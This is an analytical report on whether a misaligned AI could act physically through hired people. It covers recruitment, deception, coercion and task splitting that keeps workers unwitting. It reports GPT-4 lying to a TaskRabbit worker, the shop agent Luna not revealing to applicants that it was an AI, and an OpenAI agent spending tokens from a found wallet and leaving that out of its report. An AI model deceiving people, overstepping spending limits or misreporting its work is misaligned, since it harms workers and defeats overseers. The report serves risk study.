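# Can a misaligned AI use hired people in place of robots?

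## What would it mean for an AI to act through hired people?

Most AI systems are software running on servers. They take in text, images and data, and produce text, images and commands to other programs. An AI agent is a system of this kind that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It can send email, fill in forms, write and run code, and spend money if somebody gives it access to an account. It needs a machine or a person to do physical tasks, such as moving a box.

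An AI system is misaligned if it has aims that the people responsible for it would reject. One argument in AI safety is that such a system could do physical harm by hiring people, even if it were kept away from robots, automated laboratories and factories. How far this argument succeeds depends on how well hired people can stand in for machines, which is largely a question of evidence.

### The basic terms

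A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines misalignment as the pursuit of unintended objectives. A misaligned AI need not be malicious. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper on crimes that AI agents might organise, repeats a mundane example in which a user asks an agent to boost a social-media account and the agent posts a great deal of disinformation because it attracts views.

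Physical actuation means causing changes in the physical world, by machine or by hand. A robot arm that moves liquid from one tube to another does this, and so does a technician with a pipette. Writers on robot safety often use a narrower definition. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research laboratory for the safety of intelligent robots, define "physical AI" as AI that acts directly on the physical world, and they exclude systems that act through human intermediaries. That exclusion is sensible for people who study robots, but this report is about AI that acts through hired people.

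A human actuator is a person who carries out physical work on an AI's instructions, knowingly or not. For example, Semafor reports that an AI agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

An actuation restriction is a rule or technical barrier that limits an AI's access to robots, automated laboratories or factories. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes one in a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses experiments based on earlier results and machines carry them out. The agent interprets data and picks the next measurements within limits approved by a researcher. It cannot access the instrument directly or change the limits. Laboratory services check and log each request, and nothing runs until a researcher has approved the whole campaign and switched it on.

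### Why restrict the machines?

Robots bring dangers of their own. *Embodied AI* (2025) warns that malicious users who get past a robot's safety guardrails could have it detonate explosives or collide with people. Alt and colleagues stress that such harm is hard to undo and that the robots may be hard to stop, since shutting down a fleet could mean sending people to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. They also raise the prospect of robots that build and repair other robots. Finally, they argue that because a coup needs soldiers who will go along with it, a sufficiently automated army cuts the number of people who must agree from thousands to a few.

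The reverse of the coup argument is the best short case for actuation restrictions in general. As long as an AI needs people to do physical work for it, it needs their cooperation, which they can withhold.

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) raises a more specific worry about automated laboratories. A person can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots run it in another, and this automation helps everyone, not only legitimate researchers. The paper relays a proposal that cloud laboratories, which run experiments remotely for customers, should check who those customers are, modelled on the self-regulation that companies selling synthetic genes already practise. It also calls for screening and audit at the point where digital instructions become physical operations.

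The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three things that would have to come together before people lost control of an AI system: the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. Experts disagree on which capabilities would suffice, and propensities are hard to test, partly because models can often detect when they are being tested. An actuation restriction also has the practical advantage of working on access alone, so it is useful even if nobody knows what the system would do with that access.

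An AI without robots may still be able to act through people. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes how an AI could pay people for help, blackmail them, trick them, or simply ask. It compares this to crime bosses running their empires from prison. It also suggests that an AI far more intelligent than any human might need no robots at all, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. That suggestion is conjecture about a hypothetical system, and the prison comparison is weaker than it looks because a jailed boss usually starts with a loyal organisation outside.

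Krook makes a more modest version of the point that is harder to dismiss. He argues that an AI agent can get physical tasks done by hiring a person, whereas earlier work assumed that agents could not do such tasks, or could do them only once robotics had advanced. The agent then has the use of everything a body can do, from driving a car to dealing with somebody face to face, and even of the senses, since a courier can report whether food smells off. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes this as buying physical presence that bypasses the technical boundary of the agent's runtime, the software environment that is supposed to confine it. Even a perfect barrier around the instrument in the self-driving laboratory would not stop the agent there from asking a technician in another building to run the sample, if it also had an email account and a budget.

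Robots are not the usual way to do physical laboratory work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, found in its winter 2025–2026 survey of AI tools for biology that laboratory robotics was not widespread, and that even advanced laboratories typically needed a human operator's physical help. For now, a rule that covers only robots would leave out the people who more commonly do this work.

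### Ways of getting a person to act

"Hired" is shorthand for several arrangements, and they differ in ways that matter later.

The most ordinary way for an AI to act through hired people is to employ them openly. Fortune (2026) describes a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, where an AI agent named Luna hired two full-time workers. Their formal employer is Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, and they have guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Workers like these come back every day and get better at the job. They also learn a lot about whoever employs them and can complain to other people.

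The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists one-off errands that AI agents have offered on one website, including collecting a registered parcel from a post office and holding up a sign in a crowded place for $100. The worker sees only a single errand, and the relationship ends afterward. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) explains why security researchers care about such trivial jobs. They used to assume that an attacker who needed accomplices had to find them through dark-web forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts. That was slow, which limited the size and speed of the physical part of an attack. A marketplace where software can post a job and release the payment removes much of that delay.

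Persuasion can work without money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the ability to convince others to take certain actions or hold certain beliefs. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the users who demanded the return of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that tended to flatter people, after the company switched it off. The model had made no effort to rally them. Krook cites an English court case in which Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man with a mental illness, told his companion chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen, and the chatbot encouraged him. The judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason he went ahead. The case is evidence that a chatbot can strengthen someone's resolve, but poor evidence that it can recruit, because Chail already had the plan when he told the chatbot about it.

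The same report defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This need not involve a scheme. *If Anyone Builds It*, for example, mentions a language model whose output brought hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. Deception is also easy to combine with the other methods, since an AI can pay people a real wage while telling them a false story.

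The last method is coercion, which means getting someone to act by threatening them. Krook cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair. Coercion is risky for whoever uses it, because the victim knows something is wrong and has a strong motive to tell someone if a safe chance comes up.

### Who knows what

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between witting workers, who know that the work serves a harmful or illegal purpose, and unwitting workers, who do not.

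Criminal law has dealt with unwitting human actuators for centuries, and calls them innocent agents. Krook retells an old English case, *Saunders & Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but did not convict the wife, who had passed on the poison unwittingly.

The line between workers who know a job is crooked and workers who don't is not always clear. Some will suspect it and deliberately avoid asking, and the law may treat this wilful ignorance as guilty knowledge. Whether an AI can use such workers in practice depends on whether they are suspicious enough to stop or call somebody.

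One way to keep workers unwitting is task splitting: dividing a plan into jobs that each look harmless to the person doing them. Krook compares it to a heist film, where the crew get their instructions on a need-to-know basis and sometimes only the mastermind has the whole plan. (He also observes that in such films the original plan almost always fails.)

### Four claims to test

"People are no substitute for robots" is too vague to check. It contains at least four separate claims:

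1. People are slow. An AI has to find them, brief them and wait for them.
2. People make errors. They misread instructions, or improvise, or do the job badly.
3. People refuse or report. Some turn down work that looks wrong, and some go to the police.
4. People leave traces. Every hire adds messages, a payment and somebody's memory of the job, and any of these can become a leak, meaning a disclosure or record that lets outsiders discover the operation.

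Those who think hired people would serve a misaligned AI well enough argue that it could work around their slowness, errors and refusals, and the traces they leave. In their view, the AI could make up for slowness by corresponding with a thousand applicants at once and running their jobs in parallel. To reduce errors, it could pay three people to do the same job and use the best result. If someone refused, it could hire the next applicant, or it could deceive people so that they had no reason to refuse. Splitting up tasks and giving false explanations may also leave a set of records that each look innocent.

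These replies have drawbacks, and they can undermine one another. Running jobs side by side doesn't help a plan in which each step depends on the one before. Hiring three people where one would do triples the number who might talk. A worker who doesn't know what a job is for has less reason to refuse it, but is also less able to notice when it has gone wrong. The same operation has to overcome all four limits at once, so it isn't enough to show that each can be overcome somewhere, by some method.

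Human weaknesses can help a misaligned AI as well as hinder it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that people acting as a check on AI agents get used to approving things, misunderstand the risk in front of them, and rubber-stamp recommendations that the agent has framed confidently. Rubber-stamping would help a harmful plan succeed, though the plan may also fail because people misunderstand something.

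Hired people also have to be compared with real robots, which break down and need somebody to set them up. Some robots leave detailed records of their work. The self-driving laboratory described above, for example, logs every request the agent makes. But a robot has no conscience, and it won't mention a strange job to a friend, as a hired person might.

### What a restriction is worth

The containment value of an actuation restriction, such as barring an AI from using robots, is how much it lowers the chance that a misaligned AI's harmful plan succeeds, or how long it delays the plan. To use invented numbers, if a plan would work one time in five with robots and one time in ten with hired people, barring robots halves its chance of success. If the plan would work one time in five either way, barring robots might still delay it, but the delay helps only if someone uses the time to notice the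 plan or prepare for it. The value will differ from plan to plan, because the work required could range from moving one parcel to running a factory.

All of this assumes that a misaligned AI exists and has some freedom to communicate and to spend money. How likely that is remains open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experts who consider a severe loss of control implausible and others who take human extinction seriously as an outcome. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 recent studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. They state that the phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The studies tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier, and the group's main criticism was that laboratory results may not carry over to real use, so the risk could be higher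 or lower than the studies suggest.

The assumption about spending matters as much as the one about aims. Krook notes that an agent can hire through an ordinary freelance site only after a user has given it card details or a login. Whatever its aims, a system with no money and no way to contact strangers has far fewer ways to recruit people. But limits on money and messages are separate from limits on robots, and an AI company could impose either safeguard without the other.

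## Can AI systems already hire and manage people?

AI agents have hired strangers for errands, interviewed job applicants and run a shop with human staff. In each case with a detailed public record, a person or company supplied the account, the money or the legal identity that the agent used. How much each case shows about AI's ability to hire and manage people therefore depends on how much of the job the agent did itself.

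### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known case comes from a safety document that OpenAI published in 2023 about its model GPT-4. In one test, the model got a worker from the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 falsely replied that it had a vision impairment.

ARC Evals, the group that ran the test and is now called METR, later published most of the log. Its write-up, *The TaskRabbit example*, shows that the model had a lot of help. In the instructions, the testers told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, named a paid service that solves them, and told it to hire a person to open an account there. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name, a phone number, an email account and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher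 did the clicking and typing, and was "fairly forgiving" when the model's commands were ambiguous.

GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker, who had the account open about 15 minutes after saying hello. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA. It planned to delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself, but the copy would have been no better at solving it. The researcher replaced that line with one pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the model continued from there. It sent the worker a screenshot, entered the answer and got a second puzzle, at which point the worker asked whether the model was a robot. The model lied in reply without prompting from the researcher, having just reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

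The worker solved the second puzzle too, but GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip before entering the answer, and by then the CAPTCHA had timed out. The researcher didn't want to trouble the worker again and ended the run, so the model never got into the account it had paid for.

The testers allowed this much help to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach, and they stopped allowing it in later evaluations. Because of the help, the test is only weak evidence that GPT-4 could have hired anyone unaided, though it is decent evidence that a worker will accept a poor excuse from a paying stranger.

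### Who posts the jobs on RentAHuman?

By February 2026, software could hire people through a marketplace called RentAHuman, which holds payment in escrow until the work is done. Within two weeks of its launch, the site reported 539,000 registered workers. Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar's *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* collected all 303 job posts that were publicly visible on 20 February.

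Of these, 204 came through the ordinary website and 52 through its API, an interface that lets one program send commands to another. The other 47 came through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. Mehta and Deshkumar call the API and MCP posts programmatic, and together they number 99, or 32.7%.

A programmatic post doesn't necessarily come from an autonomous AI. A person can write a short script that posts jobs through the API, or dictate a post to an AI assistant and approve it. Mehta and Deshkumar accept this and look for further signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. Some posts told workers to submit results to an address that a computer uses only to reach itself, which makes sense only if a program on the poster's own machine wrote the text. These are good signs that software did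 the posting, but they don't show that software chose the goal, since a spammer's script would leave much the same pattern.

Mehta and Deshkumar also call 32.7% a lower bound, because a bot that drives an ordinary web browser looks like a human visitor. They are right about automated posting, but the figure doesn't set any bound on the share of posts made by AI agents acting on their own initiative, which could be far smaller.

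Workers on the site had even less information about who or what had posted a job. The field for poster type was set to "human" on 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 programmatic ones.

Some of the requests were for physical tasks. An account named Clawdia posted a request for someone to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. One named Claude offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the GPS coordinates attached. But 91.7% of the posts allowed remote work. Mehta and Deshkumar count 14 posts that needed someone on the spot and give this as 8.3% of the total, although 8.3% of all 303 posts is 25. They may have calculated the percentage from the 168 posts still open, since 14 is 8.3% of 168. On either count, physical errands were a small share of what people and programs requested.

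The two researchers sorted the posts that worried them into six classes of abuse:

| Kind of job | Posts | Median price |
|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts in bulk or for fraud | 8 | $13 |
| Standing in for somebody else, for example in job interviews | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Gathering or checking information about places and people | 12 | $10 |
| Following and commenting on social media for pay | 5 | $1 |
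| Helping with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Signing up to services to collect referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |

The paper's abstract gives $25 per worker as the median price of abuse, but that is the median for all posts, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. Four of the six classes had lower medians. The classes also vary widely in how sinister they are. The information-gathering class includes the glacier photographs and seven posts from an automated system that had workers phone a public library. At least one of those posts only had the worker ask for the opening hours.

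Many people applied for these jobs and very few got one. A single post can seek hundreds of workers, so the 303 posts offered 12,049 places. The preprint gives inconsistent figures for places filled and applications received. In one passage, 295 places were filled (2.4%), but a table gives a fill rate of 0.8%, or fewer than 100 places. The text also describes 295 of the 303 *posts* as wholly or partly filled, which cannot be right because 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The number of applications is 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in the table, and only the second matches the table's breakdown by channel. Even the lower number of applications and the higher number of filled places give about 100 applications for every place filled.

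This may be partly because some posters take the work and disappear without paying. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a post requested, sent proof, and never got a reply or payment. Of the 37 posts marked as completed, 35 had no filled places, which is consistent with this explanation but could also mean that posters lost interest and closed the job. RentAHuman was also two weeks old and in the news, which tends to attract more curious workers than serious customers.

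The gap suggests that an AI that wants to recruit would have had enough willing people to choose from. Posters seldom chose someone and saw the job through. However, applying takes only a minute, so an application is weak evidence that someone would turn up in Barcelona with a drink.

Mehta and Deshkumar then asked whether the site could have caught the abusive posts with little effort. They wrote seven rules, mostly keyword searches, plus checks such as whether a post offered many places at a very low price. The rules flagged 52 posts (17.2%), of which the researchers considered 51 abusive.

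That result probably overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the posts and then tested them on the same posts. They also re-examined two borderline posts that the rules had caught and counted both as abuse, and they left obvious spam out of the false positives. Their total of 51 abusive posts is inconsistent with the 35 in their six classes. The results still show that the crudest posts were easy to spot and that nobody at the site was removing them. One post openly asked for 100 new accounts with shared passwords and stayed up for its full term. Mehta and Deshkumar concede that a more careful poster could get around the rules by rewording.

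### Andon Market

Most marketplace errands end quickly, so Andon Market, the San Francisco shop where the AI agent Luna directs human staff, is a better test of whether an agent can manage the same people for months. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna's orders were to open a shop and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and works through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card.

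Claw Times, relaying Andon Labs' launch post, reports that within five minutes Luna had set up profiles on three job sites, written a job description, uploaded the company's articles of incorporation and published the listings. More than 100 people applied, and Luna interviewed about 20 of them. It made some offers after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

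Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. When Andon Labs' staff asked about this, it replied that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", since it would confuse people and put off good candidates. When one applicant remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, Luna admitted that it was an AI and had no face, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Moneywise notes that Felix Johnson told reporters he had been wary because of AI scams, but he still took one of the jobs.

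Luna also found painters through the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. Another time, it picked a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront.

Luna was worse at running the shop. The day after opening, it lost track of the staff rota and emailed every employee asking somebody to come in. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. It also bought too many scented candles, which Bloomberg mentioned in its headline. The founders told Good Morning America that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and made $2,000 in sales.

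In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee. The company wrote in a blog post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), that to its knowledge this was the first time "an AI boss has fired a human employee". The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but never took the formal step its own rules called for. It had logged only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed's Japanese digest of The Decoder's report.

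Andon Labs' staff ended this by telling Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then asking whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the worker go, and the staff did so after reviewing the recommendation. Co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

Andon Labs does quite a lot for Luna, although a blog post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, insists that any failure would be Luna's own and "not a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain". Its founders signed the lease, because Luna could not, and the company obtained the permits. Luna's five-minute job listing also relied on a real company's papers. Andon Labs staff still approve significant purchases, handle personnel matters and make sure that workers get paid when Luna cancels a shift. As the formal employer, the company would also be legally responsible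 for the workers.

The experiment was still a real test, since Luna chose the stock, set the prices and picked the staff. But an AI working against the people responsible for it would have to find a substitute for each thing Andon Labs supplied, or secretly use what those people supplied.

### Where would the money come from?

Krook observes that an agent needs somebody's card or login before it can hire, and this is true of both GPT-4 and Luna. Hiring people for individual jobs needn't take much money. At RentAHuman's median price, GPT-4's $250 would pay for ten jobs and Luna's $100,000 would pay for 4,000. Permanent staff and premises cost much more. Andon Market's rent alone is $90,000 a year.

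The easiest source of money is probably a budget somebody gave the AI for legitimate work. Andon Labs' staff approve Luna's significant purchases, but a $25 errand might not count as significant. However, the founders write that they are "monitoring every interaction", and the card leaves a record of every payment. A company that bought an AI manager to save on staff costs might watch it less closely.

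An AI could also try to earn money. So far, agents running shops have been bad at this. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its staff, and describes one that offered customers credits amounting to a loan on terrible terms. Andon Market had lost about $13,000 when Bloomberg reported on it. Results are improving, however. In Project Vend, an earlier shop experiment at Anthropic's offices, a newer model with better tools largely eliminated loss-making weeks. Running a shop is also a hard way to make money. An agent selling software work online would not need a lease or stock, and we can learn little from these experiments about how well it would do.

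An AI can borrow money if it has a sponsor. Luna applied for a loan, and Mediafax's *Experiment. Pe o stradă din San Francisco a fost deschis primul magazin*, a Romanian report, says the lender approved it. Any lender would have been assessing an incorporated company with a shop, which an AI on its own would not have.

The remaining option is theft. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had spent funds from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission. The model was in internal training on 26 June, and its task included publishing code on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network that requires a fee in test tokens. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "supplied no funded wallet" and had not allowed the model to spend from any account it came across.

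The model first tried to get free test tokens, but failed. It then checked 362 addresses belonging to recovery phrases that developers commonly use. A recovery phrase is a string of words that unlocks a wallet. One address held enough tokens to pay the fee, and the model spent them. In its recorded reasoning, the model considered whether this was ethical and concluded that it was, because the tokens were worthless and seemed abandoned. It then reported the job done without mentioning where the fee had come from. OpenAI found out three months later, after it had expanded its monitoring. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* gives the date as 25 September.

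The episode demonstrates only modest ability. The tokens had no market value, and the wallet's key was effectively public. Real money protected by a phrase that every developer knows would probably be taken before an AI could find it. The agent's behaviour is more troubling. When it ran short of funds, it took somebody else's and left that out of its report, and nobody noticed for three months. It did this to finish its assigned task, so the behaviour did not require a hidden aim.

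An AI system could in principle pay people with stolen cryptocurrency. Thirteen of the 303 posts on RentAHuman offered payment in cryptocurrency. There is no public case of an AI agent stealing money of any value and using it to hire people.

Finally, some work costs nothing. The researcher who followed the Instagram page did it for free, because the poster got the result before any payment was due. This works for very small tasks done by strangers whom the poster will never need again.

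### Which steps can an agent handle?

AI agents can already post jobs and get applicants. Luna did both, and so did another agent at a café that Andon Labs runs in Stockholm. Fortune reports that this agent advertised for a barista, screened the CVs, held phone interviews and made offers.

AI agents can mostly select people for ordinary jobs. Pirate Wires reports that Luna had hired three people before the dismissal, and one bad hire in three can happen to a human manager too. No one has shown an agent selecting people for discretion or loyalty, and a short call about retail experience would reveal little about either. Anthropic reports that its own shop agent is still worryingly naive about impostors, so an AI recruiting for something illicit might well hire an informer.

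Paying is technically trivial once the money exists. Getting it without a sponsor is the unsolved part.

Today's agents are plainly poor at supervising people over weeks. According to TechFeed's digest, Andon Labs explains that they follow direct instructions well but are bad at retaining knowledge for long and at acting without a prompt. The shop also stops operating when its manager, Luna, is offline. During one such outage in June, two visitors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs, and the employee on duty could not take their money because nobody had authorised it. The visitors spent about two weeks sorting out the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

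How easily an AI can check hired work depends on the form in which the result comes back. GPT-4 tested its new account by trying to log in. The system that had workers phone the library received their answers as machine-readable data, though a worker who made up the opening hours would have been hard to catch. Physical work is harder to check. Luna had cameras in the shop but recorded barely a third of the late arrivals. In Stockholm, the staff checked the AI. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on how the café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and proposed cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas could correct the agent because they knew the purpose of the work, which unwitting workers don't.

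A misaligned AI with a modest budget could probably hire people today to do a few separate errands, if each is simple and its result is easy to verify. No agent has publicly managed to keep a crew working on one project for months without people supporting the agent. That finding is about particular models, and developers are trying hard to improve memory and follow-through for commercial reasons.

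## Are hired people slower than robots?

One robot already in place will usually finish a task before one stranger has replied to a job advertisement, but an AI could hire many people. Whether people are slower depends on which of three things is being measured.

### Three measures of speed

Start-up delay is the time between ordering the work and a worker or machine starting it. For people, it includes advertising the job, choosing and briefing workers, and travel. Job time is how long one worker or machine spends on a single job. Daily output is the number of jobs the whole workforce finishes in a day.

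People can lose on start-up delay and job time and still win on daily output. Suppose an AI has thousands of identical jobs, such as checking the labels on crates, and can use either 20 robots or 1,000 people. The figures are invented:

| | 20 robots | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up delay | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Job time | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Working day | 24 hours | 8 hours |
| Daily output | 2,880 jobs | 16,000 jobs |
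| Time to finish 100 jobs | under 2 hours | just over 2 days |
| Time to finish 100,000 jobs | about 35 days | about 8 days |

The robots are far ahead on a small batch. The people catch up at 6,000 jobs, three hours after they start, and finish a large batch weeks earlier than the robots, but only because there are 50 times as many people. If there were 112 robots, their daily output would also be slightly higher than the people's.

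The advantage disappears if the jobs have to be done in order. If the AI recruits a new person for each of ten such jobs as it comes up, recruitment alone takes 20 days. A single robot would finish all ten in under three hours. The AI could avoid most of that delay by keeping one worker for all ten jobs, which would take two days of recruitment plus five hours of work.

In practice, the time hired people take to start work varies a lot. The TaskRabbit worker GPT-4 hired had opened the account about 15 minutes after saying hello, but that job was online. On RentAHuman, most openings for workers were never filled.

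### How many people and how many robots?

Lennon (2026) reported for UN News that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency, projects that 4.9% of the world's workforce, or about 186 million people, will be unemployed in 2026. These figures imply a workforce of about 3.8 billion. Chronicle India's *The Employment and Social Trends 2026* gives the ILO's wider count of 408 million people who want paid work but cannot get it.

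The number of industrial robots in use grew by 9% in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*, a Romanian report from DCNews, puts the total more exactly at 5.08 million, with 603,000 installed during the year. There is roughly one industrial robot in use for every 750 people in the world's workforce. IFR expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which would not change the ratio much.

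Humanoid robots are far rarer. The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* reports IFR's first count of them, which leaves out consumer and military models. Counts for 2026 vary. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* and WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) relay three research firms' figures, and The Business Times adds a bank's forecast:

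| Who counted | Shipped, January–June 2026 | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2030 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | – | over 750,000 | TechNode |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | over 50,000 | – | The Standard |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | about 60,000 | 500,000 | WAM |
| Bank of America | – | 90,000 | 1.2 million | The Business Times |

A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese firms alone shipped over 30,000 humanoids in the same six months, more than any of the research firms counted worldwide, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The figures for 2025 are just as uncertain. Counterpoint's growth rate implies about 16,000 humanoids that year, more than twice IFR's total. Still, on any of these counts, people outnumber humanoids by tens of thousands to one.

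An AI couldn't use most of these people or robots, since the people have jobs and the robots have owners. But people would be easier to get, because strangers can hire them through job sites, while very few factories would let a stranger operate their robots.

### What the machines can do

An industrial robot is typically an arm, fixed in one spot, that repeats a programmed movement quickly and without rest. People or other machines have to bring it the right parts in the right position. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* describes AI that helps such robots anticipate breakdowns and plan their own paths, but an arm with this AI still can't leave the factory.

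Professional service robots move around more. IFR (2026) puts shipments at almost 250,000 in 2025, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics. Others clean floors or work in hospitality. These robots are useful in buildings set up for them, and most can do only a narrow range of jobs.

Humanoids are supposed to remove that restriction by working in places designed for people. So far they mostly aren't used for ordinary work. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate training data for AI. Carmakers were testing them in single- or double-digit numbers per plant. DCNews adds that Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, was not yet in large-scale use.

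The research firms disagree about how much this changed in 2026. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments. Counterpoint, as United Daily News reports in Chinese, puts entertainment, education, research and data collection at over 60%, guiding visitors at about 19%, manufacturing at 13% and warehousing at 5%. The firms may be classifying uses differently, since a robot that performs at a shopping centre could count as commercial. If Counterpoint is right, only about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in half a year.

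### A laboratory run by GPT-5

The strongest case for robots being faster than hired people is in automated laboratories, where the work is repetitive and precise and suitable equipment is already installed. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran one of the most detailed public tests. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how GPT-5, a model from August 2025, directed experiments in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory.

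The task was to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. These contents, called the lysate, are mixed with DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients, and a great many recipes are possible. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much of it each recipe produced.

GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts. It laid out each experiment on a plastic plate with 384 small wells, which held four copies each of 78 recipes, plus controls. After each round, it analyzed the results, wrote notes interpreting them and designed the next batch. It also asked for more than 20 new ingredients. A separate program checked that the machines could physically carry out each design. The team had GPT-5 write twice as many designs as they needed because some failed this check.

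The machines measured out the liquids, kept the plates at 30°C for about 20 hours and read the glow. Robot arms and a track carried the plates from one instrument to the next.

Ginkgo's staff did the rest, which was a lot of work. They wrote all the instructions that ran the machines, prepared the lysate and other ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the equipment. When GPT-5 noted that copies of the same recipe were giving very different results, staff tested the ingredient solutions by hand and reformulated some of them. They also bought the new ingredients GPT-5 asked for, except for most of the enzymes, which nobody sold.

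Over six months, the laboratory tested nearly 30,000 recipes on 480 plates. The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe ($698), and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

The gain is real, but not all of it came from GPT-5. The $698 figure comes from another group's paper, so differences between the two laboratories may account for some of the improvement. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, but by then Ginkgo's staff had improved the lysate and the DNA, and OpenAI had given GPT-5 internet access and the other group's paper. The machines also put the same dose of lysate and DNA into every well, a smaller dose than the other group's recipe used. Those two ingredients made up over 90% of that recipe's cost, so part of the saving probably came from the set-up rather than from GPT-5's search. The $422 figure is for reactions that people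 ran by hand in small tubes. The same recipe yielded about a tenth as much protein in the plates that the machines used.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science, and that autonomous laboratories remove that bottleneck. The timetable only partly supports this. The machines made each round very large, but the rounds were still slow. Six rounds took six months, although the reaction takes less than a day. The last three took only two months in total, but that still leaves weeks per round for running dozens of plates through shared machines and for people's work in between.

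A rough calculation suggests that people could have matched the speed of the AI-driven laboratory, although Smith and colleagues believe that this scale and speed would have been impossible without it. If each recipe has 15 ingredients and a technician takes five seconds to add one, filling the 312 test wells on a plate takes six and a half hours. That is about a working day, so four technicians could fill 480 plates in six months. They would struggle with the tiny volumes, which the machines measured in billionths of a litre, and they would get bored and make mistakes. An AI that used people for this kind of work would therefore lose more in precision than in time.

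### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that people will be the main physical workforce for advanced AI at first, but that robots will later far surpass them. They call the paper a rough research note. It comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar care about its speed partly because many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure.

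They expect three stages:

1. AI-directed human labour, in which AI plans the work and people carry it out.
2. Fully autonomous robot factories.
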